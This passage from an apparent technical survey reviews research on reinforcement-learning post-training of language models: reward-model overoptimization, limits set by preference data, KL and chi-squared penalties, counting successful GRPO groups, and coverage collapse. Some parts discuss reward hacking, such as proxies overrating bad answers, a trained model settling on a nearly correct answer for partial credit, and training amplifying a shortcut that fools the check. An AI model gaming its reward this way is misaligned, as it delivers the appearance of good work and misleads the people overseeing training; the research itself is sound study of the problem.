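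Reasoning training doesn't always move a model far, however. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. One copy learned by SFT to imitate a larger model's solutions, and another learned by RL with a reward for correct final answers. On a standard maths test, the SFT copy diverged more from the base model (0.372, compared with 0.084 for the RL copy), but its accuracy rose less, from 60.4% to 77.2%, compared with 87.8% for the RL copy. A second SFT copy, trained on longer reasoning, reached 85.0%. On a test of following instructions, the first SFT copy fell from 69.2% to 41.4%, while the RL copy stayed at about 70%.

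*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using Lin and colleagues' categories. Its starting models had already been through instruction training, so the last two rows below don't measure distance from a base model.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL, Llama-2-7b (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
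| RL on reasoning problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

RL again changed the model less than SFT did and improved it more. On new problems of the kind used in training, Qwen3-8B improved from 41.2% to 44.5% with SFT and to 52.2% with RL. This is probably because RL reinforces answers the model already writes in its own wording, whereas SFT also teaches it the wording of the example answers, which adds divergence beyond log(1/p).

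Small changes from RL can still have large effects. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by different RL methods, DAPO and SimpleRL. The next-token probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The team then had the base model solve competition problems, but took the next token from the SimpleRL version wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the level of the SimpleRL version. When the SimpleRL version solved the problems instead, substituting about 29 base-model tokens per answer cancelled the gain.

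At the positions that changed most, the trained model's first choice was usually already among the base model's top three. But DAPO also changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about, and a check based on uncertainty, like the one Fei and colleagues propose, would miss those changes.

A distance measured after training depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues used the same base model and the same set of problems for SFT and RL, and the divergence still differed more than fourfold between the two. The distance also doesn't show how many samples or training steps a method needed. The researchers could identify the thirty-eight tokens per answer only because RL had already produced a model that put them in the right places, so the small number of tokens doesn't mean that little training was needed.

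## How much optimization a reward can bear

To close a gap of log(1/p) nats, training has to move the model at least that far from its starting point, and the reward has to stay reliable over that whole distance. A reward model usually learns from answers produced by models close to the starting point. If its scores stop tracking quality after 5 nats, training towards a behaviour that needs 7 may well make the model worse before it gets there. A developer therefore needs to know how far the model can move before the reward becomes unreliable, as well as how far the behaviour requires it to move.

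### Gold reward rises and then falls

The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Tracking the true reward throughout optimization would take far too many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or RL, and tracked the gold reward. All the starting models had already been through SFT.

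The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and count the gold reward from zero at the start. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b d)

RL: gold reward = d × (a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much early optimization helps, and b measures how quickly the benefit wears off.

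The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b), and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's d and so four times its divergence in nats. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence, beyond which the model is worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

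One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34. From 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

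Larger reward models could be optimized against further before the gold reward peaked. In the RL runs, the coefficient *b* fell steadily as the proxy grew while *a* hardly changed, so a larger proxy made the peak later and higher. More preference data also helped, but the effect did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

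The size of the starting model mattered much less. A 6B model started out better than a 1.2B model and so had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The comparison covers only two sizes, but if the result holds more widely, the limit on optimization depends mostly on the reward, and a developer can't find it by measuring the base model alone.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, got a different result for model size. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts using DPO and two similar methods, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell, even though these methods use no separate reward model. In the runs with the loosest KL limits, it peaked after only a quarter of the data. The 1B model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9B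 model held up better. The two results on model size may be compatible, because in DPO the trained model also serves as the reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models help.

Proxy errors that are unrelated to true quality don't seem to explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then selects partly for noise. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must cause the decline. Kwa and colleagues proved that under a KL penalty, light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality don't stop the true reward from growing. Since the open reward models they tested looked light-tailed,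 they suspect that errors and quality are not independent, and that the answers a proxy overrates most tend to be bad ones. Length is a plausible example. If longer answers are usually better in the preference data, the reward model learns to favour length, and optimization then pushes length past the point where it helps.

A limit on KL divergence, measured in nats, applies only to the optimization method used to find it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL used far more divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. They warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized, because some changes to a model add divergence without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although RL reached a higher peak.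 A developer who found the limit with best-of-n sampling, which takes little compute to run before training, would probably stop an RL run too early.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty changed where a run ended up but not the gold reward at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. They cautioned that this could depend on their settings, and later work is more favourable to the penalty. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that RL without regularization usually improved only modestly on the SFT model, and that a KL penalty worked "decently well".

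Fresh preference data should raise the limit. Suppose a developer splits an RL run into k rounds, trains a new reward model on fresh data for each, and covers a distance of d/k per round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the RL formula gives a total of d × (a − b log d + b log k), which is b d log k more than a single round of distance d would give. Gao and colleagues derived this but didn't test it.

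### A budget set by the preference data

How far the limit depends on the amount of preference data remained open until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a formula for it. In a simplified model of training, they proved that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the divergence budget, M is the number of comparisons, and s (p in the paper) is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(1 + 2sM) sets the ceiling, so once K passes log(1 + 2sM), a larger divergence budget can't raise the ceiling.

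In this model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from one normal distribution, and each prompt makes a random share s of the responses relevant. The developer picks pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting model's answers don't depend on reward, so their reward is average.

The first half of the proof gives the limit from divergence. For any positive number t,

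t × gain ≤ K + log(average of exp(t × (reward − mean)) under the starting model).

This is the earlier formula for the divergence of a tilted model, turned into an inequality. The tilted model achieves equality, and no other model with the same divergence gains more. For normal rewards the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

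The limit from data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2sM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the trained model picks the best relevant response that appears in the data, or settles for an average one. Its gain is then at most the expected maximum of zero and about 2sM normal draws. The exponential of t times a maximum is never more than the sum of the separate exponentials, which on average is at most (1 + 2sM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

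gain ≤ log(1 + 2sM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the previous bound with log(1 + 2sM) in place of K, so the same choice of t finishes the proof.

A developer can get fairly close to the ceiling. One way is to rank about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. For each prompt, the model then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. The gain has the same form as the ceiling, with log(s√(2M)) as the limit from data. When K and s√(2M) are both large, the gain and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels don't change the ceiling, but they can lower the guaranteed gain.

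To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. They used a 70B reward model for the gold labels and Qwen3 base models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters as proxies. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any n.

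The peak gold reward grew in line with √(log M). With noiseless labels, this fit had an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) between 97% and 99% across the three proxy sizes. Reweighting the answers by exp(β × proxy reward) instead of taking the best of n barely changed R². When noise flipped about a third of the labels, R² was still around 95 to 96%. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, R² was 99.2% for √(log M), 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

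The evidence is strong for a logarithm but weaker for its square root. Plain log M reached 99.0% on the same proxy, and did slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. The similar fits are unsurprising, since log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. But the square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

The researchers also fitted the curves to the height of the peak, not to the divergence at which it occurs. Each curve has a free intercept and leaves out s, so a good fit does not confirm that the data can support exactly log(1 + 2sM) nats. The researchers found each peak using the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have.

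We can still compare this budget with the required divergence. Suppose M = 300,000 and s = 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration. The data then support log 601, or about 6.4 nats. A behaviour with a base probability of 1/1000 needs 6.9 nats, so the data fall half a nat short. About 500,000 comparisons would be enough. For the budget to cover log(1/p), 1 + 2sM must be at least 1/p, so the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/p. A behaviour with a base probability of one in a million would need about 500 million comparisons.

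The result is very sensitive to s. With s = 0.01, the same 300,000 comparisons support 8.7 nats, and with s = 0.0001 only 4.1. Aouad and colleagues don't estimate s, which they describe as a stylized measure of how far preference data carry over from one prompt to another. At s = 0.001, the 6.4 nats is only an upper bound, because the matching guarantee requires s√(2M) to be at least 4 and it is 0.77 here.

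The theory's biggest simplification is to treat the rewards of different responses as independent. After thousands of labels in favour of correcting a user's mistake, a real reward model will give a high score to a correction it has never seen. In the theory, it learns nothing about a response that nobody compared, so s has to account for all such generalization. A shortfall of half a nat is therefore a reason to collect more comparisons or check the reward model more carefully, but it doesn't mean training will fail. Real rewards also aren't exactly normally distributed. The gold scores on all four prompts the researchers examined were skewed towards low values. The researchers used no human preferences, and they only selected or reweighted the answering model's responses without training it.

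The theory doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, because if the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, going over budget neither helps nor hurts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar selection problem in which too much optimization does great harm. An agent chooses how to act by maximizing a fixed proxy that carries limited information about what its designer wants. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts at random, and specifying a safe proxy would take an impractical amount of information. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

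### KL or chi-squared as the safeguard

Training can fall far short of the ceiling on the gain, as Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed errors shows. Suppose one answer in a billion gets an undeserved 1,000 points. If training raises the frequency of such answers to 1%, the average proxy reward goes up by 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.15 nats. If one answer in 10^18 also gets an undeserved million points, training can get the same 10 points with a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

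Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting the chi-squared divergence instead. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of how many times likelier each answer has become, minus one. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it hardly registers an answer that is extremely unlikely at the start and only slightly less so after training. For the two cases above, the measures move in opposite directions:

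| Undeserved points | Frequency before | Frequency after | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

However, when Kwa and colleagues searched for text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scores too highly, their best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 to the average reward. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, though a cap distorts the reward if some outputs should receive very large rewards.

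Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting model's answers, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward on those answers. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r.

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If chi-squared is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If chi-squared is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. A developer can estimate r before training by having people grade a sample of the starting model's answers, and can check the proxy gain and chi-squared during the run.

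The chi-squared penalty had only a small practical advantage over the KL penalty in the chatbot experiment, where a large reward model again stood in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between repeated KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

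For agents that act over many steps, what the penalty applied to mattered more than which measure it used. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalizing changes in the agent's individual actions failed to improve on the starting policy with either measure, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the situations the agent reached, together with its actions there, worked well with both measures.

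The theoretical case for chi-squared is stronger. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization. If rewards range from 0 to R and the tilt strength is β, KL-penalized training can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(βR). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + βR. When βR = 10, the limit drops from about 22,000 to about 11. They implement the added penalty as a one-line change to DPO.

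Chi-squared also relates the gap to how much reward can be lost through errors in the reward model. For a model that always succeeds at a behaviour with base probability p, and otherwise keeps the starting model's preferences, chi-squared is 1/p − 1. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses chi-squared plus one, here 1/p, to measure how poorly the starting model covers good answers. It proves that when a reward model has a typical error of ε on the starting model's answers, every method of choosing answers can, in the worst case, earn at least ε/(4√p) less true reward than the model that always succeeds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.05, the shortfall is 0.05 for a behaviour that appears in one answer in 16, and 0.40 for one that appears in one in 1,000.

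They also proved that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n is too large, and saw this on school maths problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. Their own sampling rule, based on a chi-squared penalty, avoided the fall. But no sampling rule can avoid the worst case, in which a behaviour that is a hundred times rarer requires a reward model with a tenth of the error.

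## Counting successes to predict whether reinforcement learning works

Training can fail even when the reward is perfectly accurate, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce a behaviour that never earns a reward. Before training, a developer can estimate how often the behaviour will earn one. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, expressed this estimate as a single number and compared it with the outcomes of more than a thousand training runs.

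### The key and the hammer

Such a comparison needs an accurate figure for how likely the model was to show the behaviour at the start. To get an exact one, the researchers wrote the whole pretraining corpus themselves. It consists of 9 million short text games in which a player must leave a room blocked by obstacles such as a locked chest. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, for example a key and a hammer. On most chests, the key works four times in five and the hammer does nothing. On about 5% of chests, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failed attempt produces the word "nothing", so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock.

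After one failure with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 21%. After two it is 57%, and after three 87%. With one try left, the hammer works if the lock has changed, and the key works 80% of the time if it has not. The hammer is therefore the better choice when the chance of a changed lock is above 44%, so a good player switches to it after the key has failed twice.

The researchers trained small models, most with 10.7 million parameters, from scratch on these games and then trained them further with RL. They varied how often players in the corpus switched in time after two failures, from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. The base models switched about as often as their corpus did.

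The RL algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success scores 0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. If all four fail or all four succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

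Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one of every 23 decisions in the corpus, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one of every 232 or less often. Those 90 runs made the models worse. The key still opened most chests, so training kept rewarding it, and the small probability the models had given the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half.

Between these extremes, a run usually learned to switch tools on every kind of obstacle or on none. Of 210 runs tested on nine kinds of obstacle, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of changing tools after repeated failures.

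### The expected number of successful groups

The researchers say that a run takes off if it learns the switch for more than half of the nine obstacles. To predict this, let p be the starting model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at a given problem. A group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the model's pass@N on that problem. Adding this up over every group in the planned run gives

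expected successful groups = sum over groups of [1 − (1 − p)^N].

Wins with the key don't count, because they reinforce the old habit.

Across 400 runs, about 10 expected successful groups gave one chance in ten of taking off, 35 gave even odds, and 80 gave nine chances in ten. With G for the expected number of successful groups, the fitted curve is

chance of taking off = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ G)).

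A standard run had 102,400 attempts, which makes 6,400 groups of 16. If p were the same on every problem, the formulas would give:

| p | Gap, log(1/p) | Groups with a success | Expected successful groups | Chance of taking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 14.9% | 951 | almost certain |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 1.6% | 102 | 97% |
| 0.0003 | 8.1 nats | 0.5% | 31 | 42% |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 nats | 0.2% | 10 | 10% |

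When p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the gap grows by only a third, to 9.2 nats, but the chance of taking off falls from 97% to 10%. A run ten times as long would restore the 97% chance, so how hard a 9.2-nat gap is to close depends on the training budget.

The same number of attempts can produce very different numbers of successful groups. In the experiments, nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with 400 groups of 256. Only about 20 of the 400 problems have a changed lock. Trying the key twice and then winning with the hammer takes six moves, and about half of the problems allow only four or five. That leaves about ten groups in which an attempt could win with the hammer, however many attempts each group contains.

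For this reason, a developer should calculate p separately for each problem. Suppose a behaviour succeeds in 10% of attempts on 1% of the problems and never on the rest, for an average of 0.1%. The standard budget then gives about 52 successful groups with 16 attempts per group, but only 4 with 256.

Repeating problems also helped. When the same 400 problems appeared eight times each, all ten runs took off instead of one. The extra training steps were not the cause, because spreading 1,600 different problems over four times as many steps made no difference. With groups of four and the total number of groups held fixed, the formula predicted that about six of ten runs would take off, regardless of repetition. The actual number rose from six when each problem appeared once to ten when each appeared 32 times. The formula uses the value of p before training, but p can rise with practice. After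 100 steps, it had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times.

A larger budget helped, as the formula implies. No run at the standard budget had learned the switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 expected from the curve. This match is not an independent test, because the researchers fitted the curve to all their runs from base models, including these 20. But the result does show that the switch was learnable and that the earlier runs had been too short. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve gives a 50% chance of learning it at about 40 times the standard budget.

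One long run worked better than several short ones with the same total budget. A single run took off for nine of ten base models, but when the researchers divided the budget into eight restarts, at least one restart took off for only three of ten. Each restart discarded any progress the model had made towards its first successes.

The researchers then made twelve changes to the training recipe, including changes to the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model, which ranged from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. In every case, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts or of distinct problems solved. But the number of successful groups required depended on the recipe. A lower learning rate raised it by a factor of two to three, and a strong KL penalty by a factor of about one and a half. The researchers could predict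 the effect of a new recipe from the others only if its settings lay between those they had already tried. Developers therefore can't assume that the threshold of 35 applies to their own training runs.

### Raising and lowering the starting rate

Clay and colleagues carried out a similar test on ordinary pretrained models, using the film quote described earlier. They made two extra versions of each model by SFT before RL began. One version trained partly on the quote, which raised its starting rate. The other trained to avoid the quote, which lowered the rate to zero in 10,000 samples. With a pass/fail reward, RL changed the rates as follows:

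| Model | Raised by SFT | Unmodified | Lowered by SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Every version that started above 3% ended above 90%, and no version that started below 0.5% got past 10%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the quote and so never learned it. After SFT raised its rate to 42.8%, RL raised it to 100%. The researchers varied the starting rate within one model family and one task, which is better evidence that the rate matters than a comparison between unrelated models would be.

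The competition mathematics problem described earlier fits this pattern less well. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate on the quote, yet a pass/fail reward raised it only to 10.2%. At that starting rate, more than a quarter of groups of eight would contain a success, so a shortage of successful groups probably doesn't fully explain the small gain. The measurement is also rough because Clay and colleagues tested each version on 128 attempts, so 3.9% means about five correct answers and 10.2% about thirteen. When SFT raised the starting rate to 26.6%, RL raised it further to 85.9%.

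### Credit for partial progress

The unmodified model stalled on the mathematics problem only when the reward was pass/fail. With a graded reward (often called a dense reward), it reached 92.2%. The problem asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation describes two lines, which contain 51 and 67 such pairs. Both lines include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Counting that pair twice gives the wrong answer, 118.

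Clay and colleagues used a 32B language model to judge each solution. The judge gave credit for five steps, from 0.05 for setting up the algebra to 0.25 for subtracting the overlap. An answer of 118 earned 0.6, and 117 earned 1. Later steps earned more because equal credit might have let the model being trained stop at an incomplete solution. The reward also penalized repeating early steps, since models often collect partial credit that way.

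Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time once the previous steps are right. It solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. With a pass/fail reward, only about 4% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. With credit for each step, more than 99% of groups contain both an attempt that gets the first step right and one that doesn't, so the model can learn from nearly every group. As it improves at the first step, it reaches the second more often.

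A general measure of training difficulty therefore has to take the reward into account. Any number calculated only from the starting model and the correct answer, such as a KL divergence, a success rate or pass@k, is the same for both runs on the mathematics problem, although only one succeeded. Developers can sample groups of answers from the starting model, score them with the reward they plan to use, and see how often the scores within a group differ. This measures only how often the model will learn something, and what it learns may not be the intended behaviour.

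Partial credit did not help every model. Qwen3-8B never produced the film quote in 10,000 samples before training, and still never produced it after training with the graded reward. Qwen2-1.5B's success rate rose only from 0.31% to 7.0%. On the mathematics problem, the version whose starting success rate SFT had lowered to zero never gave the correct answer, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. An answer of 118 earns that much credit, so the model may have learned to give this nearly correct answer.

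A graded reward can also teach the wrong thing when the model could already have learned from a pass/fail reward. After SFT on the film quote, Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quote less often with the graded reward than with the pass/fail reward. A close misquotation earned almost the full graded reward, so getting the last few words right added little.

### Coverage and the base-model barrier

Theorists have tried to establish which properties of a base model determine how much sampling is needed to improve it. Chen and colleagues measure coverage by the share of the target's answers that the base model leaves uncovered. For a budget of n samples, an answer is uncovered if the target is at least n times as likely to produce it as the base model is. They proved that best-of-n sampling with a budget on the order of n succeeds when this share is small and can fail when it is large.

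KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same probability ratio, so a few extreme answers can dominate it. Suppose one base model gives 99% of the target's answers about the right probability but makes the other 1% too rare by a factor of e^1000, so the target's divergence from it is about 10 nats. Another base model makes every good answer 148 times too rare, for a divergence of 5 nats. The first model is much better to train, despite having twice the divergence, because it will almost always give a good answer on its first try, while the second has only about an even chance of giving one in 100 tries.

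Ordinary next-token prediction improves coverage, and can do so faster than it reduces the divergence. Chen and colleagues call this the coverage principle. For example, an answer that the target gives once in a million times may never appear in the training text. If the model then gives that answer zero probability, the divergence is infinite, but only a millionth of the target's probability is uncovered. The principle applies to answers like those in the pretraining text, so it doesn't help with intended behaviour that is absent from that text. It also bears more directly on sampling than on RL. For methods such as GRPO, Chen and colleagues say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

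*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves that an algorithm for RL with a KL penalty must sample from the model at least a minimum number of times, which depends on the base model's coverage. The paper counts these samples separately from requests for a reward, so the algorithm would still need them to find good answers even if rewards were instant and unlimited.

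Training can require an enormous number of reward checks when a base model does no better than chance on some prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied simplified language models in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. On prompts where the base model gives the right answer with probability p, the number of reward checks needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. To reduce the error over all prompts, however, training must eventually improve the model's answers to the prompts where the base model does worst.

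The likelihood quantile for an error rate of 5%, for example, is found by ranking the prompts by the base model's chance of answering correctly and taking the value 5% of the way up from the bottom. The number of reward checks needed to reach that error rate can grow as one divided by this value. Suppose a base model has at least a 1% chance of success on 90% of prompts and does no better than random guessing on the rest. Reinforcement learning can bring the error rate down to about 10% with a moderate number of reward checks. Getting to 5% requires success on some of the remaining prompts, where a random guess is right once in 10^20 tries if the answers are 20 tokens long with ten choices for each token.

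Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier. They proved that in the worst case no algorithm with a pass/fail reward can avoid it, and that better pretraining on the same number of examples doesn't remove it. A reward that checks every token removes the barrier because the model can then search for one token at a time, so the amount of search grows with 20 × 10 = 200 instead of 10^20.

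One study simulated training a base model on 32 clusters of prompts with 128-token answers. The model's initial chance of success was below one in a trillion on four of the clusters. Training with a pass/fail reward never improved those four, while training with a check on every token did. The study also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model did better on most problems, but both versions failed on the hardest. This is weak evidence of a barrier to learning, because the study sampled only 64 answers to each problem, and a model with a 4% success rate would get all 64 wrong about 7% of the time.

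The theorem also describes the worst case, in which practice on prompts the model can solve doesn't help with those it can't. In the puzzle experiments, this practice helped a great deal, since models learned to switch tools on obstacles where they had never tried switching. So a base model with no measurable chance of success on a prompt may still learn to answer it if the prompt has enough in common with easier ones, but we can't tell whether it does from the success rate on that prompt alone.

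### How good coverage can disappear during training

A prediction based on the starting model also assumes that the model's chance of success won't fall during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that it can fall drastically, even while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse.

The user who asks how many days of antibiotics to take for flu might get one of three kinds of reply. A full correction scores 1, vague advice to ask a doctor scores 0.8, and anything else scores 0. The base model writes the correction with probability 1/16 and the vague advice with probability 1/3, so its average reward is 0.33. In the basic RL method that Huang and colleagues analysed, each reply's preference score (the number from which the model computes its probability) changes in proportion to the reply's probability times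 its advantage over the average reward. This product is 1/16 × 0.67, or 0.04, for the correction and 1/3 × 0.47, or 0.16, for the vague advice.

The vague advice gains almost four times as much as the correction, even though it is the worse reply, because the model writes it more often. As training continues, vague advice replaces the zero-scoring replies and the average reward approaches 0.8. The correction still scores above average, but it is now so rare that each update barely changes how often the model writes it. The average reward therefore hardly improves for a long time.

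Huang and colleagues simulated these rewards and starting probabilities, with 100 different replies that scored zero. The basic method took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99, even without sampling noise, since they computed every update exactly. By the earlier measures, this base model was close to its target. Its gap was log 16, or 2.8 nats, and sampling would have found the best reply after 16 tries on average.

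The delay can be much longer when the best two replies have almost the same score. In the proof, the best reply starts with a probability of one in six. If the runner-up scores 0.9997 and training has to bring the average reward within 0.0001 of the maximum, the best reply's probability first falls below one in ten billion. But a model stuck on the runner-up would lose only 0.0003 of reward. The collapse is harmful only if that small difference in score reflects an important difference in behaviour, for example if a reward model scores a correct medical answer just above a fluent wrong one.

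A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty strong enough to do so would also stop the model from reaching the target. Huang and colleagues instead propose a strong penalty towards a recent copy of the model, which the developer replaces with a newer one at regular intervals. Each stage of training then makes a small improvement without losing much coverage. In the simulation, replacing the copy every 100 steps cut the number of steps needed to reach an average reward of 0.99 from 7,364 to 2,911, and replacing it every ten steps cut the number to 520. They prove that several such methods keep training manageable when the base model has good coverage, although the full proofs cover only simplified models that learn from fixed features.

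The puzzle models showed a milder version of the same problem. The key was the familiar action that usually worked, and in runs without repeated problems, the chance of winning with the hammer fell to 0.7 times its starting value after 100 steps. This made the expected number of successful groups too high, whereas it was too low when repetition made p rise.

### From puzzles to real models

Counting successful groups is useful for a model of any size because, under GRPO with a pass/fail reward, a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to the update. A shortcut that fools the check also counts as a success, so training can amplify a hack that was rare at the start.

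The sudden take-off may be less general. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that it happens because all their obstacles follow one pattern, so success on any one strengthens the same mechanism in the model. Real training sets mix many kinds of problem, and a model might learn some of them and not others. The experiments with the film quote and the mathematics problem don't test this possibility, because each involved training a model on a single task.

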